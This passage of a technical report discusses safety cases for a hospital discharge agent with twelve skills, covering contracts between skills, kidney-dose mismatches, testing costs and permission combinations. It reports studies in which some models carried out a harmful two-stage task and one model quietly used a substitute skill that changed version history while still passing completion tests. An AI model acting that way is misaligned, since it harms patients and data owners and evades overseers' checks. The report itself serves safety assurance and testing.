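| Change | One frozen argument | Modular argument | What a living case adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected dosing table | Review everything | Review the dosing module and retest the complete agent | Marks the old dosing results as out of date |
| A new sentence in the letter skill's description | Review everything | Review the letter module and retest the complete agent | Marks results that depend on which skills the model opens |
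| A new host model | Review everything | Review almost every module | Marks almost all test results as out of date |

### Writing contracts for two skills

Modules can stay separate only if the hospital knows what each skill needs from the others. An assume-guarantee contract sets this out. McGeorge and Glomsrud write it as a pair, K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions and G is a guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. If any assumption is false, the contract does not require G to hold.

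The contracts for the kidney-function and dosing skills might look like this. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood.

| Skill | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | The patient is within the agent's intended use. The record contains the patient's age, sex and weight, and a dated creatinine result. The patient's kidney function is steady. | Estimates how much blood the kidneys clear, in millilitres per minute, without adjusting for body size. Attaches the date of the blood test. Gives no estimate if any input is missing. |
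| Dosing | The patient is within the agent's intended use. The kidney estimate is in millilitres per minute, is not adjusted for body size, and reflects how the kidneys are working now. It carries the correct date. The medicine is not a liquid, and the patient does not have very little muscle. | Proposes a dose within the pharmacists' agreed range. Gives no dose if the weight is missing or the kidney result is more than seven days old. |

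One skill's guarantee discharges another's assumption when it gives the hospital good reason to believe that the assumption is true. Let E stand for everything outside the two skills, including the patient record, the harness and the staff. The argument then has four steps:

1. E makes the kidney-function skill's assumptions true.
2. The kidney-function skill therefore delivers its guarantee.
3. That guarantee, together with E, makes the dosing skill's assumptions true.
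4. The dosing skill therefore delivers its guarantee.

Staff can check step 3 one assumption at a time:

| What the dosing skill assumes | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| The patient is within the intended use | A check by the harness when the agent starts |
| The estimate has the right unit and is not adjusted for body size | A guarantee from the kidney-function skill |
| The estimate has the correct date | A guarantee from the kidney-function skill |
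| The medicine is not a liquid, and the patient does not have very little muscle | Pharmacists, who set the doses in these cases themselves |
| The estimate reflects how the kidneys are working now | Nothing yet |

The last row describes a real danger. After a sudden kidney injury, creatinine takes time to rise, so an estimate based on it can make the kidneys look healthier than they are. The kidney-function skill assumes this is not happening, and the dosing skill relies on its estimate. Both skills could meet their contracts and the agent could still propose an overdose. The hospital could ask the ward doctor to confirm that the patient's kidneys are stable before the agent starts. People can have contracts too. In the ferry example, the organisation that puts the ferry into service must guarantee that the ferry has a valid route and a safe minimum distance from obstacles.

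Contracts also help staff catch a dangerous update. Many laboratories adjust kidney estimates to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Suppose a new version of the kidney-function skill starts doing the same. For a small patient with a surface area of 1.4 square metres, an adjusted figure of 50 means that the kidneys clear about 50 × 1.4 ÷ 1.73 = 40 millilitres per minute. If a medicine needs a lower dose below 45, the dosing skill would fail to reduce the dose. A busy pharmacist might also miss the error, because both figures look plausible. But staff can catch it by checking the new version against the written contract, which it breaks. In general, a new version can replace an old one without affecting other skills if it makes no extra assumptions and still guarantees everything the old one did.

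Kelly recommends that an assumption describe the result a module needs rather than how another module produces it. The dosing skill should therefore require an unadjusted estimate in millilitres per minute, not "the output of version 1.4 of the university's skill", so that the hospital can switch suppliers.

Kelly also recommends stating the limit of what is acceptable rather than the ideal. This advice already applies to the dosing skill. In the hospital's tests, three of the 200 patients had a dose slightly outside the agreed range, which strictly breaks the skill's guarantee. The pharmacists could set a wider limit, beyond which a dose is unacceptable, and keep the narrower range as a target. They should base the wider limit on clinical evidence and set it before the next round of tests, or it will look as though they moved the limit so that the skill would pass.

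Matching claims is the first of SCSC's four checks for joining modules. Staff also have to check that the modules' contexts agree, that every claim they refer to exists, and that the support is strong enough. Staff can easily neglect the context check. In SCSC's example, one module needs something to hold seven days a week, but the module that supports it only covers Monday to Friday. The discharge agent could fail in the same way if the hospital tested its pharmacists' checks only on weekdays and then sent patients home on Sundays.

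When a language model is involved, a contract will usually hold most of the time but not always. The agent opened the dosing skill in 579 of 600 runs, or 96.5%. If an argument depends on five contracts and each fails in at most 1% of cases, at least one of them could fail in up to 5% of cases. The 5% limit applies even if the failures are related, but only if the hospital measured the rates in the configuration it is using.

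### What aircraft and car makers ask of the integrator

Other industries already let a supplier assess a part before anyone knows exactly where it will be used, but the integrator must still do important work.

Integrated modular avionics runs several aircraft functions on shared computers. Kelly cites early industry guidance, ARINC 651, which divides certification into confirming the shared computing environment, each function, and the functions together. DO-297, published by the American standards body RTCA in 2005, develops this into incremental acceptance. A regulator can accept a computer module or a program separately, and later projects can reuse that acceptance. But acceptance alone does not permit installation on an aircraft. The integrator still has to show that the assembled system works and that it is safe in that particular aircraft. A dosing vendor's evidence could similarly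 count towards the hospital's safety case without showing that the agent is safe on its wards.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a closer match for a third-party skill, called a "safety element out of context". A chip maker, for example, may not know which cars will use its chip, so it writes down its assumptions about the car and develops the chip to meet safety requirements based on them. The car maker then checks every assumption against its own design. If one is false, the car maker works out the effect, then justifies the difference, changes the car or has the chip changed.

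This would work well for skills if their authors wrote down their assumptions, but most public healthcare skills lack even a statement of scope. The hospital will often have to write both sides of the contract itself and then ask the author to confirm the skill's side.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, went further with conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. These are for systems that connect to each other during use, such as a tractor and farm equipment from different makers. Engineers write several possible guarantees for each system in advance, with the conditions for each, and software works out which guarantee applies when the systems connect. A ConSert for the dosing skill might have three levels:

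- With a recent, unadjusted kidney estimate, it proposes a dose.
- With only an adjusted estimate, it shows the pharmacist the relevant dosing rule but proposes no dose.
- With no estimate, it stops.

The integrator has to supply trustworthy run-time checks of these conditions and should not leave the checking to the language model, which might accept an undated estimate because it looks reasonable.

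### Recent safety cases for AI

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to AI. In their BIG argument (the letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded), Habli and colleagues use modular GSN to join four arguments:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy
- a system safety argument, which covers the AI's surroundings, including human oversight
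- an argument for any model trained for one specific purpose
- an argument for any general-purpose model

The host model clearly belongs in the last of these. Skills have no module of their own, but they fit best in the system safety argument because they change how the agent does its job without changing the model. Habli and colleagues want the four arguments to inform one another, and give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that giving a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous when a patient's pressure is already high, so during training the developers should penalise the model for recommending this.

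*A Structured Approach* offers templates for developers to fill in. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, then combines them into patterns for common problems. One pattern covers systems that keep changing. Another covers tasks with no agreed right answer, where developers can argue that the AI adds no more risk than current practice. The hospital could use the second pattern for discharge letters by comparing the AI's letters with ones its doctors wrote. Doses do not need this pattern, because pharmacists can agree on an acceptable range. The paper tests its approach on a government system for assessing bids for contracts, so the approach's value in a hospital is still unproven.

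AI developers and government institutes write "alignment safety cases" to show that an advanced model will not cause a catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that these cases borrow the name of an established method without following much of its practice, and that they rely too heavily on tests just before release. Engineers in other industries start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

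A partial defence is that Clymer and colleagues, whose framework was one of the first for these cases, said they were focusing on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training. Feakins and colleagues consider this insufficient, because earlier decisions affect whether the finished system is safe. Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for advanced AI, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

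For the hospital, their criticism means that the safety case should include the reasons for choosing, restricting and rejecting skills as well as the test results.

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for one stage of a model's development, because this can hide how the stages affect one another. This objection need not rule out twelve skill modules. It makes most sense when nobody joins the parts together, and Habli helped to write both this critique and the BIG argument, which is modular. Kelly had already argued that a modular safety case can deal with the behaviour of the whole system if the interactions have modules of their own.

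### Can contracts work when skills share a context?

A modular argument requires that each part's effects stay contained and that interfaces keep the same meaning after an update, but ordinary skills meet neither requirement.

Bate and Kelly (2003) explain that engineers must design a system's parts to be independent before they can argue about each one separately. On an aircraft computer, special hardware stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Engineers can argue once that this protection works and rely on that argument for every program. Skills in a model's context have no comparable separation, and even an unopened skill's description can affect what the agent does.

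The interfaces are also unreliable, because skill authors write them in ordinary language. "Adjust for kidney function" could mean reducing the dose, giving it less often or choosing another medicine. The interpretation might vary from one run to the next or when the host model is replaced, so the contract can change even if the skill's text stays the same.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They argue that failures often come from the way an agent combines its parts, and that goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend too much on circumstances to be tested like a normal software interface. They therefore want evidence from complete tasks as well as separate parts. Only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105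 about its behaviour. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that a hospital planning a living safety case will find little research to guide it.

So a purely modular argument is not good enough for twelve skills in one context. The best case for keeping some of it is that the hospital can take the most dangerous steps out of the shared context. For doses, the harness could work like this:

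1. It reads the patient's details and blood results from the record and passes them to the kidney-function script.
2. The script returns its answer in fixed fields: patient number, estimate, unit, whether the estimate is adjusted for body size, and test date. The harness rejects the answer if a field is missing or has the wrong unit.
3. The harness passes the fields directly to the dosing script, so the model has no chance to miscopy them.
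4. Only the dosing script has permission to fill in the dose field.
5. The harness copies that field into the draft and blocks the draft if the letter gives a different dose.

This argument is strong because an update to the letter skill could no longer affect the calculation, however the model interpreted its wording. Software engineers would also know how to test the contract between the two scripts, and most of it would still hold if the host model changed.

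This approach also has limits. The model still decides which medicines go on the list, and a correctly calculated dose doesn't help if the patient should have stopped taking the drug. Fixed fields can also hold the wrong values. The hospital loses some of the convenience of skills, because a skill made only of written instructions would need a new script before it could work this way.

A sensible compromise is to write separate modules for the calculations that the harness isolates, and one shared-context module for everything the model does with all twelve skills available. Staff would review the shared-context module after every skill update. This saves less work than a fully modular safety case would, but it does not falsely claim that the skills are independent.

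### The argument for the discharge agent

Clinical safety cases often start from the ways a patient could come to harm. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, used GSN for an agent that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. The argument has separate branches for giving an incorrect dose and for failing to give any dose. Aftab then applied the method to an agent already in use in NHS hospitals.

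The hospital could use the same structure. The outline below develops only the branch for wrong doses:

- Goal 1: Within its intended use, the agent does not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm.
  - Context: the intended use, and one configuration identified by the hashes of its files
  - Assumption: the hospital's risk analysis has found every serious hazard
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard, then show that the agent on the wards is the one the hospital assessed
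    - Goal 2: The risk of a wrong dose is acceptable.
      - Goal 2.1: The kidney-function and dosing skills meet their contracts. (One module for each skill)
      - Goal 2.2: Every assumption in those contracts holds on the wards. (Contract module)
      - Goal 2.3: The harness protects the calculation from the model and from other skills. (Harness module)
      - Goal 2.4: With all twelve skills available, the model does not choose the wrong medicine or give misleading instructions about its dose. (Shared-context module)
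      - Goal 2.5: The doctor and pharmacist catch enough of the remaining errors. (Staff module)
    - Goal 3: The risk of a missing medicine is acceptable.
    - Goal 4: The risk of a dangerous combination of medicines is acceptable.
    - Goal 5: The risk of a misleading letter is acceptable.
    - Goal 6: The agent on the wards matches the configuration in the context, and its evidence is up to date.

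Goal 6 has a precedent in aviation. Clive Pygott's general safety argument for aircraft electronics, included in Kelly's report, requires evidence that the system in the aircraft is the one the safety case describes.

If a new guideline lowers the dose of one medicine, the vendor updates its dosing table. The hospital reviews Goal 2.1 for the dosing skill, confirms that the skill makes no new assumptions, and repeats the tests for Goal 2.4. The kidney-function and harness modules can stay as they are. A new host model would affect much more. Goal 2.4 would need fresh evidence, and so might Goal 2.5, because staff may check less carefully if the new model writes more convincing explanations.

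Several goals would still have a hollow diamond under them. The hospital has not begun the branches for the other hazards, and Goal 2.2 is incomplete because nothing yet confirms that a patient's kidneys are stable. The hospital has no trial showing how many errors its doctors and pharmacists catch, and no tests of the twelve skills together. With these gaps, it could not claim Goal 1 even if the dosing skill's results were perfect.

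## Testing whether skills that are safe alone are safe together

The hospital has tested its dosing skill on 200 past patients, but nobody has yet run the agent on those patients with all twelve skills available. Good results for each skill alone would not show that the set is safe, because a combination can fail in three ways:

- Two skills make incompatible clinical assumptions, for instance about what a kidney value measures.
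- One skill changes whether the agent opens another, or how well it does the task.
- The skills together give the agent a set of permissions that no single skill had.

These failures need different tests. Staff can find many incompatible assumptions with a calculator and check permissions from a list, but they can detect interference between skills only by running the agent many times.

### One patient, two kidney values

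Two widely used formulas give very different estimates of kidney function for a woman of 82 who weighs 45 kg, is 150 cm tall and has a blood creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL.

Many laboratories report kidney function with the CKD-EPI 2021 formula, which estimates how fast the kidneys would filter blood in a body of standard size. For a woman with creatinine above 0.7, it is:

142 × 1.012 × 0.9938^age ÷ (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^1.2 = 142 × 1.012 × 0.601 ÷ 1.72 ≈ 50 mL/min/1.73 m²

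The older Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance and takes the patient's weight into account. For a woman, it is:

0.85 × (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = 0.85 × 58 × 45 ÷ 79.2 ≈ 28 mL/min

The difference matters for a medicine such as dabigatran, a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Its US labeling recommends 150 mg twice a day when creatinine clearance is above 30 mL/min, and 75 mg twice a day when it is between 15 and 30. Suppose the dosing skill needs the Cockcroft-Gault value of 28 to apply this rule, but the kidney-function skill supplies the CKD-EPI value of 50. The agent then proposes 150 mg twice a day, double the labeled dose.

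Neither skill has made an arithmetic error, and correcting for body size does not solve the problem. This patient's body surface area is about 1.37 square metres, so her adjusted estimate of 50 becomes 50 × 1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 40 mL/min, which is still above 30. This result satisfies the assume-guarantee contract between the two skills, which requires an unadjusted estimate in millilitres per minute. The contract should require creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft-Gault formula and specify which body weight to use for overweight patients. The rule that pharmacists set the dose for patients with very little muscle would probably not catch the error either, because 45 kg is a normal weight for her height.

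A random sample of past patients is a poor way to find this fault. For a 55-year-old man of 80 kg with a creatinine of 1.0, the two formulas give 89 and 94, and his dose would be the same with either. Suppose one discharge in 200 involves a patient whose two values fall on opposite sides of a dosing threshold for one of their medicines. A random sample of 200 discharges would have about a 37% chance of containing no such patient (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

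Staff should therefore create test patients whose values are close to each threshold. If both calculations are scripts, an ordinary program could test many more patients without using a language model. It could run both scripts on all 905,032 combinations of sex, whole-number age from 18 to 100, whole-number weight from 35 to 150 kg, and creatinine from 0.4 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, then flag every dose that differs from the pharmacists' own calculation.

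### Skills the agent never opens

Early experiments suggested that agents with many skills would often choose the wrong one. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, lists of 5 to 200 made-up skills and asked them to name the right one for each request. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20% with 200.

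Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten similar pairs, such as one skill for adding numbers and another for averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. But Li told the models to answer with a skill's name, so the experiment could not measure how often an agent would open no skill.

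Later research found that when the extra skills are unrelated to the task, agents more often open no skill at all than open a wrong one. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Qwen3.6-Max, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one experiment they installed the skill a task called for, first alone and then with 9, 19 or 29 others picked at random. Most of the decline in performance came between one installed skill and ten. In nearly all the extra failures the agent opened no skill, and it opened a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs.

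The harness also made a large difference. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code but 65% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 opened it in about 97% of runs in both. So a hospital can't rely on a published figure for its host model unless it was measured in the same harness.

In runs where the agent opened the skill, no model completed more than about 64% of the required steps on average, with important steps weighted more heavily. Han and colleagues also compared 779 of these runs with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. When an agent followed a skill badly, it completed less of the task than it did with no skill, possibly because it committed to the skill's method and then failed to carry it through. An agent that applies half of the dosing skill's rules could therefore be more dangerous than one that leaves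 the dose blank for the pharmacist.

An obvious remedy for unopened skills is to put the full text of every skill in front of the model from the start. Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, tried this with GPT-5 mini and 50 skills for finding economic data on official websites. They ran each of 360 tasks once under several conditions:

| Skills in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1% |
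| All 50 | 11.4% |
| Five that a search step chose as relevant | 28.3% |
| Five chosen at random | 24.4% |

The small differences may be due to chance, but the fall to 11.4% is far too large for that. A single skill that doesn't fit the task may also do harm. Of the 210 tasks with no close match in the skill library, the agent completed 16.7% without a skill and 11.4% with the nearest available one, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore a skill that didn't fit.

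The hospital has only twelve skills and loads them on demand, so it shouldn't expect a collapse of this size. The experiment is still a good reason not to load all twelve in full. The harness already blocks a draft if the dosing script has not run, and it would be safer to extend that check to the drug-interaction skill. If the agent never opens that skill, the draft may lack a warning, and a busy doctor could assume the drugs are safe to combine.

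### When a similar skill takes over

Skills with overlapping jobs cause more trouble than unrelated ones. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, first gave seven models only the skills they needed, then added two unrelated skills and three similar ones that did not apply. In a separate test, they kept adding irrelevant skills until the models became clearly worse at picking the right ones:

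| Model | Tasks completed with only the needed skills | With five extra skills | Extra skills before selection clearly worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 80% | About 195 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 76% | About 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 70% | About 45 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66% | 54% | Unclear, because it started from a weak score |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 26% | About 26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 14% | Not reported |
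| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 8% | Not reported |

Twelve skills is well below all of these limits, but the limits depend on how similar the skills are. Zhu and colleagues scored skill selection from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model chose exactly the right skills. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 with 50 unrelated extra skills and 0.59 with 50 very similar ones.

A hospital could easily miss this kind of failure, because the agent often finishes the job anyway. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 to test 312 pairs of programming skills that do the same job. Adding the similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. The share of tasks completed did not fall. When the agent used the similar skill instead of the original, its final reply named that skill in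 only 0.9% of runs.

In one case, the original skill's instructions were to save a note about unfinished work and not to change the project's version history. When a similar skill was also available, Haiku 4.5 used it instead and recorded the work in the version history. Haiku 4.5 completed the task with and without the second skill available, so both runs would have passed a test of task completion.

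Yan and colleagues caught such cases by listing, before any run, requirements that a competent model would not normally meet without the skill, and checking how many the agent met. Across all runs with both skills, the share of requirements found only in the original skill that the agent met fell by 5.6 percentage points. The average drop was modest because the agent still used the original skill most of the time. In runs where it opened the similar skill first, it lost more than a third of what the original skill would have added.

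The hospital's allergy and drug-interaction skills could clash in this way, since both might describe themselves as checking whether a medicine is safe for the patient. The agent might open the allergy skill, find no problem and treat the safety check as finished. To test for this, staff could run the same patients through five set-ups:

1. the drug-interaction skill alone
2. the allergy skill alone
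3. both together
4. the drug-interaction skill with an unrelated one
5. all twelve skills

They should record which skills the agent opens and score each draft on details that only the drug-interaction skill requires, such as how severe an interaction is and what to monitor. If the score falls in the third set-up but not the fourth, the overlap is the likely cause. If it falls only in the fifth, the problem comes from somewhere else in the set.

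Most of the models in these studies are less capable than the current best models, which may do better. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to test eleven models, including new ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses, but had published no results by November 2026. The benchmark's first version has only four tasks, all from biology and materials science, so the hospital will need its own tests in any case.

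### Permissions that add up

An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the internet could send a confidential file to a stranger, although neither skill could do so alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often public skills combine in this way.

Researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub and used a program to check each one for eight abilities, such as reading files, handling passwords and starting other programs. They listed ten combinations of these abilities that a cautious policy would forbid. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

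The 22.25% is best read as an upper limit for the kinds of risk the program looked for. The program searched ordinary text as well as code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" could make it report that a skill handles passwords. It also treated the agent as able to combine every ability freely, with no barriers or requests for permission. It counted pairs that could do something harmful in principle, even if no model would ever do it. The figure is not an upper limit for every kind of clash between skills, because the program would miss those unrelated to permissions, such as the kidney mismatch.

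Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 warnings, 20 for each forbidden combination, to see how many were real risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 assessed each warning, and then a person made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the warnings were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Only one person reviewed the warnings, and they saw the models' answers first, which may have influenced the result.

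The 18.2% refers to warnings, and one pair can produce several. If all the warnings for a pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs are risky. If each real warning belongs to a different pair, the estimate rises to about 7%. Twelve skills form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, so at a rate of 4% the hospital would expect two or three risky ones. The actual number could be very different because the hospital chose its skills carefully and its harness restricts what they can do.

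The researchers also tested whether models would act on a risky combination. They directly asked three Claude models, nine times each, to carry out a harmful two-stage task. Haiku 4.5 attempted both stages every time, Opus 4.7 attempted only the first stage in eight runs and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies each agreed to the whole task between one and nine times out of nine, but the researchers judged only these models' written replies.

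It would be easy to blame the skills for these results, but a control experiment points to the request itself. The researchers gave the six non-Claude models the same request while changing the skills available:

| Skills available | Runs in which the model agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the flagged pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
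| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models agreed most often with no skills loaded, so the flagged pair did not make them agree more often. There were too few runs to conclude that skills make a model safer. The control also left out the Claude models, which might behave differently. It does suggest that a flagged pair adds to an agent's capabilities, but that the host model and the request largely determine what the agent does. A hospital that changes its host model could therefore face a new risk from skills it has used safely for months.

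### Why passing every skill is not enough

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two parts can each be safe alone and unsafe together. Applied to skills, the argument is short. Suppose one skill gives the agent ability *r*, reading patient records, and another gives it ability *s*, sending messages outside the hospital. The forbidden outcome *f* is a record leaving the hospital, and it requires both abilities. Write cl for everything the agent can reach from a given set of abilities:

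- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, so the first skill is safe alone.
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, so the second is safe alone.
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}, so the two together are unsafe.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that computer security specialists have studied similar problems for decades. The result is still useful because it shows that a hospital cannot infer that a set of skills is safe just because each one passed its own review. A combination may still be safe, and staff can check it. If they list the abilities, the ways they combine and the forbidden outcomes, a program can quickly work out what the whole set can reach, although making the list complete is the hard part.

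Staff should run this check on all twelve skills at once, because three skills can be unsafe together even when every pair is safe. For example, one skill might read records, another might copy text from the agent's workspace to a shared folder, and a third might upload that folder to an outside website. These skills can leak a record only when the agent has all three.

The discharge agent has no permission to send anything, which already prevents many such problems. If staff later allowed the follow-up skill to book blood tests with an outside laboratory, they would have to recheck the whole set of skills, because the new permission could combine with any other skill.

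### The cost of testing every pair

A permission check takes seconds, but testing an agent's behavior takes many runs because the behavior varies from run to run. If a pair of skills causes a failure in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 runs without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Testing 66 pairs therefore takes 66 × 299 = 19,734 runs.

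Stricter goals cost much more:

| Goal | Runs per pair | Runs for 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures seen | 299 | 19,734 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with one failure seen | 473 | 31,218 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence in all 66 results together | 715 | 47,190 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no failures seen | 2,995 | 197,670 |

The third row addresses the risk that some unsafe pairs will pass by chance when many pairs are tested. A pair with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, so if all 66 pairs were that bad, about three would pass.

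The 6,368 runs in Yan and colleagues' study cost about $5,550 and took 542 hours of agent time. At the same average, 19,734 runs would cost about $17,000 and take about 1,700 hours, although a hospital could do many runs at once. Clinical tasks may cost more or less than programming tasks. Checking the results could easily cost more than the runs. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each draft would need about 660 hours, so it makes sense to agree on acceptable doses in advance and let a program do most of the scoring.

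The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, so running one patient's case 299 times would not qualify. The hospital's 200 past patients are too few for even the first row of the table. Many may also be irrelevant to a given pair of skills, since a patient who takes only one medicine cannot properly test the drug-interaction skill.

### Covering more combinations with fewer runs

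The hospital can save many runs by testing several pairs at once. If a discharge uses six of the twelve skills, a single run tests 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. If cases were spread perfectly evenly across the pairs, 1,316 runs would be enough to test each pair 299 times. Real cases are less even, and some pairs may almost never occur. Failures are also harder to trace, and one skill can hide another's mistake. For example, the allergy skill might remove a medicine before anyone notices that its dose was wrong.

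To find out which skills are responsible for a failure, staff can borrow the covering array from software testing. This is a short list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Twelve skills that can each be present or absent form 4,096 possible sets, but seven well-chosen sets cover every pair of skills with both present, both absent, and each present without the other. At 299 runs per set, this takes 2,093 runs.

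Covering every pair can still miss a fault that needs three things to happen together. The kidney mismatch is a good example. The table below shows five women with a creatinine of 1.1, described by age, weight and whether they take a medicine with a threshold at 30. The first four rows cover every pair of settings, but only the extra fifth patient reveals the mistake:

| Age | Weight | Medicine with a threshold at 30? | CKD-EPI | Cockcroft-Gault | Wrong dose? |
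|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 kg | No | 65 | 80 | No |
| 40 | 45 kg | Yes | 65 | 48 | No |
| 82 | 75 kg | Yes | 50 | 47 | No |
| 82 | 45 kg | No | 50 | 28 | No |
| 82 | 45 kg | Yes | 50 | 28 | **Yes** |

Twelve skills form 220 groups of three, so testing each group separately with 299 runs would take 65,780 runs. A covering array would need far fewer, but the hospital would still have to decide which patient details to vary, and the tests would not cover any detail that nobody thought of.

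It is better to spend the most effort where a failure could do the most harm. The hospital might choose six pairs for close attention:

- kidney function and dosing, because one supplies a number to the other
- dosing and drug interactions, because an interaction can change the right dose
- dosing and the discharge letter, because the letter tells the patient what to take
- approved medicines and dosing, because swapping a medicine can make the dose wrong
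- allergies and drug interactions, because their descriptions overlap
- follow-up blood tests and kidney function, because both depend on knowing which result is current

Testing these six pairs to the 0.1% standard would take 6 × 2,995 = 17,970 runs. Adding the seven-set covering array brings the total to 20,063, slightly more than testing all 66 pairs to the 1% standard. The hospital would get a limit ten times stricter on the pairs most likely to hurt someone, but weaker evidence about the rest. The same ranking could help the hospital decide which combinations to restrict and which tests to repeat after an update.

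Few hospitals have 2,995 suitable past patients for each pair, so staff would have to write some cases themselves. Writing cases is a good way to find faults, but the 0.1% limit would then apply to the mixture of cases they wrote. The failure rate on the wards could be lower if they included many difficult patients, or much higher if they forgot a common type of patient.

Some faults appear only when an agent uses three or more skills together, so even thorough tests of pairs would miss them. Under dabigatran's labeling, for example, a patient with a creatinine clearance of 45 normally takes 150 mg twice a day, as does a patient with healthy kidneys who also takes the heart medicine dronedarone. But a patient with a clearance of 45 who takes dronedarone should take only 75 mg twice a day. The kidney-function and dosing skills could pass every test together, as could the dosing and drug-interaction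 skills, and the agent could still propose twice the correct dose when it needs all three.

The order in which the agent uses the skills can also matter. Suppose the drug-interaction skill finds no problem, and the approved-medicines skill then replaces one of the medicines with a cheaper equivalent. Nobody has checked the replacement against the patient's other medicines. A test that always uses the approved-medicines skill first would miss this, so staff should test both orders and include some test patients who need a replacement late in the process.

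## Limiting which skills may work together

Instead of testing every combination of skills, the hospital can allow only some of them. It has three main options:

| Option | Who chooses the skills for a task | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Free composition | The model, as it works | A full account of what the agent might do, because tests can only sample it |
| Approved list of combinations | The hospital approves sets of skills, and the model works within one set | Useful combinations that nobody has tested yet |
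| Fixed pathway | The hospital, step by step | Flexibility, because staff must handle every patient who does not fit |

Agents normally use free composition. It needs no setup, and it works best for unusual patients whose care requires skills in an order nobody planned.

With an approved list, the harness would show the model only the skills in one tested set. If a doctor wants to reword a letter, the harness could offer the discharge-letter skill alone, which would also keep the other eleven descriptions out of the context. The list has to name the exact version of each skill. Even with an approved set, the model can still use the skills in the wrong order or leave one unopened.

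A fixed pathway takes those choices away from the model. Ordinary software runs the kidney-function skill, then the dosing skill, and so on. If a patient is on dialysis and the pathway has no branch for that, the software stops and a pharmacist takes over.

### Diabetes devices from different makers

Medical regulators have already had to decide when products from different companies may work together. The closest example to agent skills is automated insulin dosing. A person with diabetes can wear a glucose monitor from one company and an insulin pump from another, while software reads the monitor and adjusts the pump. Too much insulin can kill, so each part depends heavily on the others. The FDA created a separate class for each part:

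| Part | Job | First product | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Measures glucose and sends the readings to other devices | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Delivers insulin on commands from a separate controller | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculates the dose and commands the pump | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 |

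All three are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes for devices. A company with a similar product can usually go through a shorter review, in which it shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In return, it must meet detailed conditions on performance, interfaces and fault handling.

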